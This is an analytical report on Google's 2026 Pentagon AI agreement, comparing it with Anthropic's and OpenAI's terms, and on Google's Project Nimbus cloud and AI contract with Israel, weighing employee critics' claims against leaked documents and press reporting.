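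Turner's more general point is a little too strong. Reviewers can break a balancing rule by approving something whose harms obviously outweigh its benefits, but outsiders can seldom tell when they have done so, because the review is private. A ban is easier to check. The company can still drop it whenever it wants, and Google's lasted less than seven years, but Google had to delete it in public, and newspapers noticed within a day.

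Turner also says that the rewritten principles and the Pentagon agreement appear to violate the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons. The charge against the principles is weak, because deleting a company rule does not by itself support anyone's weapon. The charge against the agreement is stronger, because "support" is a broad word that could include supplying a model without a binding ban on its use in such weapons. Turner thinks the signatories should explain how staying at Google is consistent with the pledge, say why they no longer hold to it, or resign. This seems fair, since they made the pledge personally and Google could not change it for them.

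### The drone contest Google left

Google's internal review appears to have stopped one project. In early 2026 Google entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones. A commander would say "left", for example, and software would turn the word into digital instructions. Google's was one of the successful entries, but on 11 February the company told the government it was pulling out. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported in April that the decision had followed an internal ethics review.

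Google officially attributed its withdrawal to a lack of "resourcing". *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, UAS Vision's reprint of the full report, adds that a spokesperson spoke of focusing on projects "where our models are most effective" and did not address questions about the review. Some employees who had worked on the entry were disappointed, which suggests that the technical team had wanted to continue.

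Later stages of the contest called for "target-related awareness and sharing" and for control from "launch to termination", so the reviewers could see where the work was heading. OpenAI remained a partner of two defence companies, but its role was limited to translating the spoken commands, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also applied after deciding that its entry did not cross its own red lines, but the Pentagon did not select it. Google was thus more cautious here than two of its main rivals.

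This is only modest evidence against the view that the 2025 rules permit everything, because the review may not have caused the decision, and Google has never said what the reviewers objected to. The case was also unusually easy, since it involved a single project with a stated military aim. When Google signed the Pentagon agreement about eleven weeks later, reviewers had a customer to assess but no particular use.

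After that signing, a Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company still held that nobody should use AI for "domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight". This is narrower than its 2018 promise because it doesn't rule out weapons with appropriate human oversight or surveillance of people in other countries.

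## What does Google's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon allow?

The Pentagon agreement gives Google no veto over lawful military uses of Gemini on classified networks. Neither side has published the text, so public knowledge of it comes from one leak of its wording, a few anonymous confirmations and some brief official statements.

### How the terms came out

The Information, a technology news site, broke the story on Tuesday 28 April, the day after the signing, citing a person familiar with the matter. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) passed on the main terms the same day:

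- The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose".
- Both parties agree that the AI "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance at home, or for "autonomous weapons (including target selection) without appropriate human oversight and control".
- Google must help to adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request.
- Google has no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions.

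Other outlets soon confirmed parts of this. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that a Pentagon official confirmed the deal and that a Google spokesperson said it included API access, which lets a customer's own software send requests to Google's models. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) quotes a source who described the permitted uses as "all lawful use". GigaLaw's *Google Contract Allows Pentagon to Use AI Tools for 'Lawful' Purposes*, a short news digest, attributes the phrase "any lawful governmental purpose" to people with knowledge of the deal.

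The evidence about permitted uses is therefore good. The rest of the list depends on The Information's source, who may have seen only part of the document. But Google has not disputed any of it, and its public statements closely match the sentence on surveillance and weapons, so the leaked details are probably accurate.

Accounts differ slightly on which contract Google amended. A spokesperson quoted in The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* called the deal an extension of a November agreement. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026) identifies the original as a $200 million contract under which Pentagon staff were already using Gemini on unclassified systems. These may be the same contract. An amendment normally leaves the rest of the original in force. The original is also unpublished, so it could contain limits or permissions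 that no reporter has seen.

On 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements with Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, and added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The final announcement, published under the department's current name as the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, covers networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Pentagon's grades for systems that hold classified information. It gives the purpose as "lawful operational use" in warfighting, intelligence and administration, and mentions no forbidden uses. It also states the aim of avoiding "AI vendor lock", meaning dependence on a single supplier. With eight suppliers on the same networks, the Pentagon can more easily do without any one that objects.

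### Why "should not" binds less than "shall not"

In a contract, "shall" creates a duty, while "should" usually expresses a recommendation or a hope. For example, a landlord can go to court over a tenant's dog if the lease provides that the tenant "shall not" keep one, but usually can't if the wording is "should not."

According to The Decoder, Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, thinks the phrase "is not intended for, and should not be used for" in the Google agreement has no legal weight. It signals that Google would dislike such a use, but the Pentagon would not break the contract by going ahead. A judge might still use the phrase to interpret an unclear term elsewhere in the agreement, but that would be of little help to a company trying to stop a particular operation.

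Even a firmer verb would have left gaps, because nobody has reported a definition of "appropriate human oversight and control". Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, points out that the phrase need not mean a person has to intervene between the identification of a target and the order to fire. Because the phrase comes at the end of the sentence, it could also apply to surveillance as well as weapons. On that reading, mass surveillance of Americans would be acceptable if officials supervised it appropriately. The word "domestic" again excludes the people in Gaza and Iran whom Liguori talks about most.

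### What "lawful" covers when the law is silent

The agreement's limit to lawful purposes rules out some uses, such as planning a massacre of civilians with Gemini. But those uses would be illegal without the agreement, so Google has added no restriction of its own. Where no statute mentions AI, using it is generally lawful if the activity itself is lawful. The government's own lawyers make that judgement first, and few people are in a position to challenge them on classified work.

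The agreement leaves room for surveillance using purchased data. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that two surveillance statutes and the US Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches would all seem to prohibit mass surveillance of citizens. Legal experts told her that officials can nevertheless buy commercially available data from brokers and feed it to an AI system. For example, an agency could buy the location records of a million phones and work out who goes to which church, clinic or protest. This would once have taken so many analysts that nobody would have tried it, but a capable model makes it practical, and the purchase is still lawful.

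The Pentagon has said that it has no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, but that it wants the option of any lawful use. It may well be sincere, but a later defence secretary could drop this position without changing Google's contract. According to Axios, Congress was far from passing its own limits when Google signed.

### US rules on human control of weapons

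The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy last updated in January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires rigorous testing, but it does not ban autonomous weapons.

"Appropriate" is deliberately loose here too. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls it "a flexible term" because no single level of judgement suits every situation. An officer who decides when and where to release a weapon may satisfy the directive without approving each target. A Pentagon statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* claims that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the directive's wording does not guarantee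 that.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* leaves a larger gap for a product like Gemini, because it excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". It probably doesn't cover a language model that runs on a server and advises people about targets, however much they rely on the advice.

The directive is also the Pentagon's own policy, so the Pentagon can easily change it. On 5 June 2026, less than six weeks after Google signed, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive so that needless obstacles would not slow deployment, according to Senator Ruben Gallego's office. Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to raise concerns that a rapid revision could shorten testing and weaken human judgement over the use of force. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just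 Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version.

Congress could make the standard harder to remove by putting it in law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee included a requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in its draft of the annual defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A statute would outlast any one defence secretary, but the word "appropriate" would still leave the standard flexible.

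### A hypothetical request to rank targets

Suppose an analyst on a classified network gives Gemini drone images, intercepted messages and a list of 200 buildings, and asks it to rank the 20 most likely to contain enemy commanders. This case is hypothetical but plausible. The Decoder reports that the US military has used Project Maven, which Palantir now sells, to select targets in the conflict with Iran, with support from Anthropic's Claude.

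Enemy commanders are legitimate targets in war, so the request almost certainly has a lawful government purpose. The duty to weigh likely civilian deaths against the military advantage falls on the commander who orders the strike. A poor ranking from Gemini would not make the analyst's question unlawful.

The "should not" sentence applies directly to this request because it mentions target selection. But it discourages target selection only without appropriate human oversight, and here the analyst reads the list and an officer approves each strike. If the officer approved all 20 strikes in two minutes without opening any images, Google could reasonably say that this was not appropriate oversight. The Pentagon could disagree, and on Bullock's reading it would not have broken the contract even if Google were right.

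Gemini might refuse, since commercial models often decline requests to help hurt people. The Pentagon could then ask Google to adjust the filter, and Google would have to help. Its engineers would learn that the military wanted answers to such requests, but they might never learn more than that, because they would not need to see the list of buildings to adjust the filter.

The officer, acting under orders and the rules of engagement, decides whether to attack. The analyst's colleagues and superiors can see the exchange, and so can inspectors with the right clearance if the Pentagon keeps a record. Google probably can't see it. The analyst, the officer or a military lawyer can refuse to go on. Google has no right to refuse this request and could only try to end the whole contract, on terms that outsiders don't know.

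Directive 3000.09 would probably not apply, because Gemini has only produced a list. If engineers connected the list to a drone that attacked the top building without further human action, the combined system would be an autonomous weapon, and the directive would require a design that allowed for human judgement. Google would then have much better grounds to object, but would still have no power under the agreement to stop it.

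An unnamed Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that models like Gemini are still too slow and large to run inside something like a drone. The researcher was more worried about precedent, because terms that companies accept for today's models will be hard to tighten for more capable ones. This seems right, and it is a better reason to worry about the weapons wording than anything Gemini could do on a battlefield now.

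### The terms Anthropic refused

Anthropic had stricter terms and lost the Pentagon's business by insisting on them. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, describes Anthropic's earlier arrangement, under which a government version of Claude ran on classified networks. The contract prohibited domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons with no human involved in the decision to kill. Software could refuse requests or flag them for later analysis, and Anthropic engineers on site could monitor queries. It isn't clear whether the contract guaranteed the engineers' access or the Pentagon just allowed it.

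Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, gives this sequence of events. In January 2026 Hegseth directed officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "supply chain risk", a label that excludes a product from the Pentagon's systems on security grounds. Three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

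The Pentagon said it feared that Anthropic might switch Claude off, or change it, at a bad moment. Officials said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad, apparently the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding and said it had no back door or remote "kill switch". Liguori wants Google to ask how customers have used its products, as the Anthropic executive reportedly did, but the Pentagon treated that questioning as evidence against Anthropic.

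Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes. On 27 August a federal court in California set aside the designation made under the narrower statute. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) also reported. The majority held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product, in the sense of the statute, openly and with good motives. They thought Anthropic did so by shaping how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version. They rejected Anthropic's claim that the Pentagon was punishing it for its views on AI safety, and found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

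Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the statute targeted sabotage and deceit, not a contractor that honestly enforces its own restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. Her reading seems more natural for a law about hostile tampering, but the majority's view stands for now.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, since it had reversed panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018. The petition still appeared to be pending then, and the exclusion remained in force.

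By 27 April the Pentagon had already blacklisted one of Google's main rivals for refusing the same language, so Google knew what might happen if it refused too. That makes its decision to sign easier to understand, but it does not explain why Google also agreed to adjust its filters on request, which OpenAI apparently did not agree to do.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal hours after Hegseth said on social media that he would blacklist Anthropic. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, later admitted that the deal was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Lawfare, and the company said it would renegotiate parts of it.

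OpenAI has published some of the wording of its agreement with the Pentagon. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) quotes a clause that permits "all lawful purposes", much as Google's agreement does. But OpenAI's text uses "shall not" where Google's reportedly uses "should not", and it bars the Pentagon from using the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Monitoring with a few constraints would still be allowed. The clauses on surveillance and weapons mostly refer back to existing law and policy, including Directive 3000.09, so their protection is limited where they rely on policies the Pentagon can rewrite.

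The difference over safeguards is probably more important. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, so by its account it could leave a refusal in place if its model refused to rank the 200 buildings.

| Company | Wording on surveillance and weapons | Who controls the model's safeguards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (earlier contract) | Contractual prohibitions | Anthropic, with its own engineers on site | The Pentagon excluded Claude in March 2026 |
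| OpenAI (February 2026) | "Shall not", mostly by reference to existing law and policy | OpenAI, by its own account | The Pentagon accepted |
| Google (April 2026) | "Should not" | Google, but it must help adjust them on request | The Pentagon accepted |

Bullock told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to give some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance, and that Google's lacked one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. Both were comparing incomplete contract texts. Bullock cautioned that unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine its assurances, and Google's base contract might contain better terms than the leak suggests. Still, if OpenAI's account is true, the Pentagon was willing in February to let a supplier keep control of its safeguards, and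 Google could at least have asked for the same.

### Did Google give up restrictions, safeguards and monitoring?

Liguori accused Google of handing over its technology without restrictions, safeguards or monitoring. As a description of the Pentagon agreement, this is close to the truth but somewhat overstated.

Liguori is right in practice about restrictions. The Pentagon must obey the law, as it would have had to without the agreement, and the sentence on surveillance and weapons appears to be unenforceable. It would have been more accurate to say that the agreement has no enforceable restrictions of its own.

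"Without safeguards" is the weakest part of Liguori's statement. Nothing in the leaked terms suggests that Google removed Gemini's filters before delivery, and the Pentagon may never ask it to change most of them. The Pentagon also has lawyers, rules of engagement and officers who can say no. But Google gave up the right to keep a filter that the Pentagon wants removed. Someone who trusts the Pentagon will find that tolerable, but Liguori plainly doesn't trust it.

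Liguori's claim about monitoring is probably correct, though harder to prove. No reported term gives Google a right to inspect how the military uses Gemini, and the staff who wrote to Pichai opposing the deal made the same complaint about classified work in general. Classified use can still be monitored, and Anthropic's engineers could apparently do so on site. Google could settle much of this by saying whether its staff with security clearances review any classified use, which it could do without revealing any operation.

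Google responded that it offers "API access to our commercial models, including on Google infrastructure", on industry-standard terms, and that this is a responsible way to support national security. It also gave Bloomberg its general position on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its fuller statement, published in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), gives examples of useful work such as logistics, cybersecurity and translation.

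The Pentagon did not agree to limit itself to those examples, which few people would object to. API access can be a safeguard because a supplier can normally screen requests that reach its own servers, but requests on an isolated military network need never reach Google. The phrase about Google infrastructure leaves open whether some of them do, and Google has not explained it. The "industry-standard" terms largely follow the standard Hegseth set in January.

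Google could defend itself better than it has by arguing that voters choose the government that commands the armed forces but not Google's executives. It could add that a commander cannot wait for a company's approval in the middle of an operation. These are strong reasons not to let Google veto individual decisions, and the agreement is reasonable on that point. They are much weaker reasons to reject fixed limits that both sides accept in advance. A "shall not" clause, with someone who has a security clearance checking compliance afterwards, would not interrupt any operation. Turner had offered Google's leaders a draft along those lines before they signed.

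## What does Google supply to Israel under Project Nimbus?

Google supplies Israeli state bodies, including the defence ministry, with data storage, computing power, office software and AI tools that analyse images, speech and text. Journalists have obtained tender documents, Google's internal risk assessments and a finalised version of the contract, so they know more about its terms than about those of the Pentagon agreement. They know much less about how the Israeli military uses the services.

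### The contract and the money

Israel's finance ministry announced Project Nimbus in April 2021. Google and Amazon would build data centres in Israel, and state bodies would move their data and software there. In its announcement, quoted in The Intercept's *Documents Reveal Advanced AI Tools Google Is Selling to Israel* (2022), the ministry said the system was for "the government, the defense establishment and others". The contract initially runs for seven years, but Israel can extend it to as many as 23, according to an internal Google document described in The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025).

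The usual figure of $1.2 billion covers both companies. Google privately expected to earn $1.26 billion by itself over the seven years, including business from local governments and health care providers, according to documents described in The New York Times' *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations*. It expected the defence ministry to be its largest customer under the contract, bringing in $525 million, compared with $208 million from the rest of the central government. Some of the ministry's spending could be for administrative software such as payroll and email.

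The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (2024) describes a 63-page Israeli tender document listing bodies that must buy any cloud services they need from Google or Amazon. They include the Bank of Israel, the airports authority and two state-owned arms makers, Israel Aerospace Industries and Rafael, whose drones and missiles the Israeli army has used in Gaza. The document does not specify which services the arms makers buy, or from which supplier. Rafael announced in 2023 that it was moving some unclassified work to Amazon.

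### The AI tools on offer

The first detailed evidence about the AI tools came in July 2022, from training documents and videos on a website for Nimbus users. Jack Poulson, a former Google scientist who runs the watchdog group Tech Inquiry, had found the site's address in Israeli contracting papers. Anyone could open it. Most of the material was standard training for Google Cloud customers, and it covered the full range of Google's cloud AI:

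- face detection, which finds faces in a picture but does not identify them;
- object tracking, which follows something such as a car through a video;
- sentiment analysis, which claims to judge emotion from pictures, speech or writing, and which many experts regard as pseudoscience.

In one demonstration of the tools, Google's software misidentified a photograph of the entrance to a Sydney amusement park, rating it more likely to be a Hindu temple than an amusement park.

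A fourth tool, AutoML, probably matters more than these three. It lets customers train a model on their own data, so an agency with many surveillance photographs could build a model with capabilities that Google's ready-made tools lack. Customers can also download the model and run it offline, where Google cannot see it.

The training materials mentioned courses for particular agencies and gave the defence ministry as an example. This is good evidence that Google offered the ministry these tools, but the documents contain nothing specific about how anyone would use them.

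Clearer evidence that Israel's defense ministry was a customer came in April 2024, when TIME's *Google Contract Shows Deal With Israel Defense Ministry* described a draft contract, dated 27 March, under which Google would charge the ministry more than $1 million for consulting. The ministry already had a "landing zone", a secure entry point to Google Cloud, and wanted to open it to more of its units. The copy TIME saw was unsigned, though a Google employee had noted on it that the signatures would be completed offline. The digital rights group EFF has since written that Google signed the deal, which is likely, though the draft doesn't confirm it.

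### What Google says about military work

Google's best-known defence is that its work for Israel is "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads" that concern weapons or intelligence. (A workload is any job that a customer runs on the cloud.) *Google Workers Revolt Over $1.2 Billion Contract With Israel* (Perrigo, 2024) reported this statement by a spokesperson to TIME on 8 April 2024. Breese links to that article but dates the statement to "this year", which would mean 2026. Google made the statement before most of the evidence against it was public, including the draft contract that TIME revealed four days after the article.

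In that first version, the spokesperson cited finance, healthcare, transportation and education as examples of ministries Google served. By 1 May, the version Google sent to The Intercept no longer named any ministries. Google has since used much the same wording, often adding that nothing has changed.

The statement may be literally true. According to the internal documents that The Intercept obtained in 2025, Project Nimbus was to cover unclassified work for the defence ministry and for Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, while a second contract, code-named Natrolite, would cover classified work. Google did not respond to The Intercept's question about its part in Natrolite. "Directed at" also describes a contract's purpose, which may differ from how the customer uses it. The Google DeepMind employees who wrote a letter of concern in May 2024 similarly pointed out that the statement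 did not deny that Google's technology enabled violence or surveillance. One of them told TIME that it was "so specifically unspecific" that nobody knew what it meant.

### Did anyone warn Google?

Liguori told Ette Media that Google was "warned both internally and by an external consultancy firm" about human rights violations before it signed the Nimbus contract. She said Google was advised to withhold AI tools and to write its AI Principles into the contract. Google's documents support nearly all of her account.

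The internal warning came in early 2021, a few months before Google won the contract. The New York Times reports that Google's lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants warned that Israel might use Google's cloud for "the facilitation of human rights violations", for example in the West Bank. They also worried about harm to Google's reputation and having to break foreign court orders.

The consultancy was Business for Social Responsibility, or BSR, which Google regularly used for advice on human rights. It made three recommendations:

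- Google should not sell AI and machine learning tools to the Israeli military or other sensitive customers.
- Google should carry out due diligence to check that customers were using the services as intended, because BSR feared it would otherwise know little about this.
- The contract should include the AI Principles, which at that time still ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance.

Google did not follow the first recommendation, although it had imposed the same limit on customers in other countries. It is unclear what Google did about the second. Google seems to have raised the third in negotiations, but Israel did not add the AI Principles to the contract. Google's staff had also recommended getting further assurances from Israel, and The Intercept could not establish whether Israel gave any. The documents indicate that Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, was to approve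 the bid personally in full knowledge of the risks. BSR and Google have not answered detailed questions about this.

Liguori's summary is slightly too broad. BSR advised Google to withhold AI from the military and other sensitive customers, not from the whole Israeli state, so Google could have followed the advice and still sold translation software to a hospital. She also left out BSR's recommendation on due diligence, which would have supported her argument about monitoring.

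BSR's advice was specific, and Google had already found it workable elsewhere, so it is a poor defence of Google to say that risk assessments exist to list everything that might go wrong. That defence is fair for the general warning, since a company that treated every listed risk as a reason to refuse would never sign anything. Israel, however, wanted its agencies to be free to use any service in the catalogue. Google could hardly have kept AI from the military on those terms, so it probably had to choose between the advice and the contract.

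### Can Google restrict or see what Israel does?

Israeli officials wrote the tender so that the suppliers could not easily withdraw. The press reported in 2021 that neither company could shut down its services or deny them to particular state bodies. When reporters asked a finance ministry lawyer whether Google could ever end the service, he replied that under the tender requirements "the answer is no".

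Google has repeatedly told reporters that Nimbus customers agree to its terms of service and acceptable use policy. The ordinary terms forbid uses that can cause death or serious injury. But according to an official Israeli overview of the contract, quoted in The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024), only an "adjusted" version of the terms applies. Israel's finance ministry keeps that version confidential. In December 2020, Google lawyer Edward du Boulay warned executives that they would have to accept a non-negotiable contract on terms favourable to Israel, and that Israel could change it without Google's consent.

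The acceptable use policy seems to add few limits. Google's staff thought there was a "relatively low risk" that Israel would break it, because they understood it mainly as a ban on harmful content such as computer viruses. They also noted that Israel's requirements would override Google's terms if the two conflicted.

The strongest evidence is the finalised contract, which The Guardian obtained with other Israeli finance ministry documents and reported on in October 2025 with +972 and Local Call. According to these documents, Google and Amazon are not allowed to suspend Israel's access even if Israel breaks their terms of service, and would face heavy financial penalties if they did. A finance ministry analysis lists only three limits on use: Israel must obey its own law, respect copyright and not resell the technology. None of these does much for Palestinians, and the last two protect commercial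 interests.

The New York Times, however, found in Google's documents that Israel had agreed Google could suspend customers who broke its terms of service or acceptable use policy. The two accounts might describe different stages of the negotiations, or the right to suspend might depend on the adjusted terms, which are secret. The finalised contract is better evidence than documents prepared for Google's executives, so the ban on suspension is probably real. Even if Google has a right to suspend customers, it could rarely use it because the terms permit almost everything.

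Google also has little ability to monitor how Israel uses the services. Its staff expected "very limited visibility" into this. Google agreed to set up a team of Israeli employees with security clearances who would join training and drills with the security agencies and receive information from the state that they could not share with the rest of the company. This team may well know a good deal about military use, but it cannot tell the executives who could act on that knowledge.

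Liguori's complaint that Google gave up restrictions and monitoring is therefore close to the truth about Project Nimbus, and better documented there than for the Pentagon agreement. She is also right that the two deals are similar, because in both the customer's own law is the main limit and Google has no veto. It is less clear that Nimbus led to the Pentagon agreement, since Hegseth was already demanding such terms from AI suppliers for his own reasons.

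### The coded warning about foreign courts

A court or prosecutor can order a cloud company to hand over a customer's data and forbid it to tell the customer. Israeli officials foresaw that this might happen in an investigation of abuses against Palestinians, and the leaked contract contains a way around such an order.

If an Italian court orders Google to hand over an Israeli ministry's data and keep the handover secret, Google hands over the data and pays the Israeli government 3,900 shekels within 24 hours. The amount is Italy's dialling code, 39, followed by enough zeros to make four digits, so Israeli officials can tell which country has the data. For the United States, whose code is 1, the payment would be 1,000 shekels. If Google concludes that the order forbids even this hint, it pays 100,000 shekels (about $30,000), and Israel learns only that some country has its data.

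The contract calls these payments "special compensation". They would come too late to prevent a disclosure, but they would alert Israel to an investigation that a court wanted to keep secret. When no gag order applies, Google has a more conventional duty to inform Israel as early as possible and to resist the request.

Former US prosecutors told The Guardian that the arrangement was highly unusual and might break the duty to keep such orders secret. Israeli officials had noted that their demands "might collide" with US law. A Google spokesperson said it was false to imply that the company was involved in illegal activity and "categorically wrong" to suggest that it would evade its legal obligations. Israel's finance ministry said it was baseless to suggest that it compels companies to break the law. Google declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted, and neither Google nor Amazon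 answered when asked whether they had ever sent the signal. There is strong evidence that the clause exists, but no evidence that anyone has used it.

### Has the military used Google's services?

The evidence of military use, as opposed to access, is fairly good for Google's cloud in general and patchy for its AI.

Internal Google documents cited in The Washington Post's *Google rushed to sell AI tools to Israel's military after Hamas attack* show that Google employees helped Israel's defence ministry and army get access to the company's latest AI from the first weeks of the war in Gaza. According to Engadget's *Google reportedly made sure Israel's military had access to its AI tools*, an employee passed on the ministry's urgent requests for more access to Vertex, Google's platform for building and running AI models, and another document contained a warning that Israel might turn to Amazon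 instead. Ynet's *This is how Google changed the battlefield in Gaza* adds that one request was for an AI assistant to process documents and audio files, and that requests continued until November 2024. Israel kept asking for more capacity over a year of war, so it was almost certainly using what it had, but the reports do not establish what for.

The commander of the Israeli army's central computing unit said in 2024 that the cloud and AI services of the big technology companies had given Israel "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza. The commander was speaking about several companies together, so it is unclear from the remark how much Google contributed. Security sources told +972 that the army made extensive use of the data centres built for Project Nimbus.

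The most specific allegation is that in July 2024 someone with an Israeli army email address asked Google's support staff to make Gemini more reliable at spotting drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial video. Google's staff offered suggestions and ran some tests, and the customer later said the problem had resolved itself. The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026) reports that the requester's name matched an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli technology firm. A former Google employee described the episode in a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, alleging that CloudEx was an army contractor and that Google had misled investors by breaking its AI Principles.

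Google replied that it had given only standard help-desk information, and that the account spent less than "a couple hundred dollars" a month on AI, too little for any meaningful use. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of large-scale help, but Google overstates how little that money could buy. Its video analysis service charges 15 cents a minute for object tracking after 1,000 free minutes, so $200 would pay for about 22 more hours of footage. The customer was using Gemini, which may be priced differently, but 22 hours is plenty for testing whether software can find soldiers. The request is good evidence that someone working with the army tried Gemini on military footage, but not that the army relied on it in combat.

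Some accounts also confuse Project Nimbus with other Google products. Breese lists the AI tools in the 2022 training materials, then writes that the ministry used "these tools" to identify and surveil Palestinians. But the face recognition reported in Gaza used software from the Israeli company Corsight and a feature of Google Photos, a consumer service that can group pictures by the faces in them. EFF says this happened alongside Project Nimbus. Google would not tell The Intercept whether it allowed the army to use Google Photos this way, and if it did, it is fair to ask why. But the episode does not show what the military did with the services it bought under the contract.

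### Did Google's services contribute to a particular harm?

Nobody has publicly shown that Google's services were used to choose targets. When TIME revealed the defence ministry's contract in April 2024, it noted no evidence that Google Cloud was used this way. The complaint about CloudEx links the drone footage to operations in Gaza without citing specific evidence.

To link Google's cloud to a particular air strike or arrest, an investigator would need to find records showing that someone processed the relevant images or messages there, then show that the results influenced the decision. Most of those records belong to the Israeli military, and Google has promised to resist foreign requests for Israeli data. The lack of proof is therefore only weak evidence that no harm occurred.

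The evidence about Microsoft is more specific, because reporters could identify the service, the kind of data and how the two were connected. An Associated Press investigation, published by Fortune (2025), found that the Israeli military's use of technology from Microsoft and OpenAI soared after the Hamas attack. According to a later report in Fortune, the army used Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to transcribe and translate intelligence from mass surveillance, and could then check the results against its own targeting systems. No comparable account exists for Google, although the army may have been better at keeping that part secret.

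EFF concedes that conclusive public evidence of misuse has not emerged for every company, but argues that waiting for it amounts to "willful blindness". This is persuasive as advice to Google, because a supplier that knows of a serious risk should investigate before anyone proves harm. But it doesn't justify saying that Google helped kill a particular person. Liguori's charge of complicity is strongest when it rests on risks that Google knew about and accepted.

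### What Microsoft could do that Google apparently can't

In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Israel was storing a vast collection of Palestinians' intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened an inquiry. In September it cut off a military intelligence unit's access to some cloud and AI services because Microsoft's terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians, but it continued some of its work for Israel.

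Microsoft's decision shows that a supplier can cut off part of a government without leaving altogether. It could shut off one unit because its contracts allowed it to. According to the leaked documents, Google and Amazon accepted a ban on this kind of action, and they beat Microsoft to the Nimbus contract partly because they were willing to do so.

The case is less encouraging about monitoring, because Microsoft acted only after journalists reported what was on its servers. This suggests that it either did not know or had not looked hard enough. Cutting off the unit may not have ended the surveillance, since intelligence sources told The Guardian that Israel planned to move the phone calls to Amazon's cloud, where the Nimbus terms would presumably protect them. One supplier's refusal will often achieve little if its competitors' contracts don't allow them to refuse.

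A supplier can still learn a lot about its customers without reading their files. In the CloudEx case, Google knew how much the account spent on AI each month and had records of the customer's support requests. Google could use similar records to notice when a military unit suddenly began processing thousands of hours of video, even if it could not stop the unit. It could also let outsiders examine how it reviews such customers without giving them access to any Israeli data. In 2025, some Alphabet shareholders proposed an independent audit of that review process, citing Project Nimbus as one of the risks. The board recommended voting against the proposal, saying Google's existing oversight was sufficient.

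## What else did Google staff try, and did it change anything?

Google staff have signed letters, occupied offices, lobbied executives, resigned and tried to form a union. None of this ended Project Nimbus or stopped the Pentagon agreement, but it made some Pentagon officials wary of Google for a while. By December 2026, about 1,200 employees in London were close to voting on a union.

### Letters to the leadership

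An early public letter against Project Nimbus appeared in The Guardian in October 2021, six months after Israel announced the contract. More than 90 Google and 300 Amazon employees had signed it internally, but they withheld their names for fear of retaliation. They asked both companies to pull out of the contract, and neither did.

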